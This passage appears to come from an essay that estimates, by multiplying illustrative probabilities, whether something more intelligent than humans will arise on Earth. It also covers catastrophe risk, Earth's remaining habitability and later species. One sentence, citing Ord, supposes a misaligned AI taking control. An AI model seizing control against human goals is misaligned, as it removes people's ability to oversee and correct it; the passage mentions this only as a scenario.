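None of these forecasts covers the whole of Earth's future. One way to think about it is to multiply three chances: that something more intelligent than any one person is possible, that nothing permanently prevents people from building it, and that civilisation lasts long enough for them to succeed. Each chance assumes that the conditions before it hold. The numbers below are illustrative guesses, not estimates from any survey:

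$$0.95 \times 0.85 \times 0.90 \approx 0.73$$

The table shows how the answer changes when one chance varies and the other two stay the same.

| Condition | Central guess | Plausible range | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is possible | 95% | 60% to 99% | 46% to 76% |
| Nothing permanently prevents it | 85% | 40% to 98% | 34% to 84% |
| Civilisation lasts long enough | 90% | 70% to 98% | 57% to 79% |

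Halving any of the three chances halves the answer, so the most uncertain one matters most. That is the chance of permanent prevention, because there is so little evidence about it. The treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons have no end date, but they have been in force for only about 50 and 30 years, so they can't show whether a ban could last permanently.

The chance that something more intelligent than humans is possible can be high because there are several routes to it. If machines had a 10 per cent chance of never surpassing people and improved biology had a 40 per cent chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be only 4 per cent, assuming the two risks were independent. Someone who thinks that living cells have a special ability should still take the biological routes into account. The chance that it is possible would be lower if the system had to outperform large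 groups of experts. If that chance were 75 per cent, the overall chance of such a system arising would fall to about 57 per cent.

Civilisation needs to last as long as the work takes. If the risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe were 10 per cent a century, the chance of avoiding one would be about 97 per cent over 25 years, 90 per cent over a century and 35 per cent over a thousand years. A very long halt would therefore make a catastrophe more likely to come first, unless people used the time to reduce the risk.

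Some catastrophes would not prevent something more intelligent than humans from arising. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of a catastrophe that destroyed humanity's long-term potential at about one in six over the next century, including about one in ten from AI that did not share human goals. If such an AI took control, it would probably be more intelligent than people, so something smarter than humans would already have arisen.

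### Hundreds of millions of years

Earth will remain habitable far longer than any forecast covers. Shulman and Bostrom give an upper limit of somewhat more than a billion years. Mills and colleagues estimate 1.0 billion years, give or take half a billion, in an extract that Cowing (2025) reprinted. Large animals would probably die out before the last microbes, but may still have hundreds of millions of years.

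Humans will remain the most intelligent systems on Earth only if the obstacles to anything more intelligent hold for as long as people survive. A war or plague that destroyed modern technology but left survivors might therefore only delay its arrival. The survivors and their descendants would have time to rebuild many times over, although they might find it harder without easily extracted coal and oil.

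If humans died out, another species might eventually build a civilisation. Mammals took about 66 million years after the extinction of the large dinosaurs to produce humans, and even half a billion years would be enough time to repeat that seven times. Apes, crows and octopuses would start with much more capable brains than those early mammals had. They might build a civilisation fairly quickly if Mills and colleagues are right, but perhaps never if the step from apes to humans was one of Carter's hard steps. If our civilisation had a 10 per cent chance of ending too soon to produce something more intelligent than people, and a later species then had a 30 per cent chance of doing so, the overall probability would rise by only about three percentage points.
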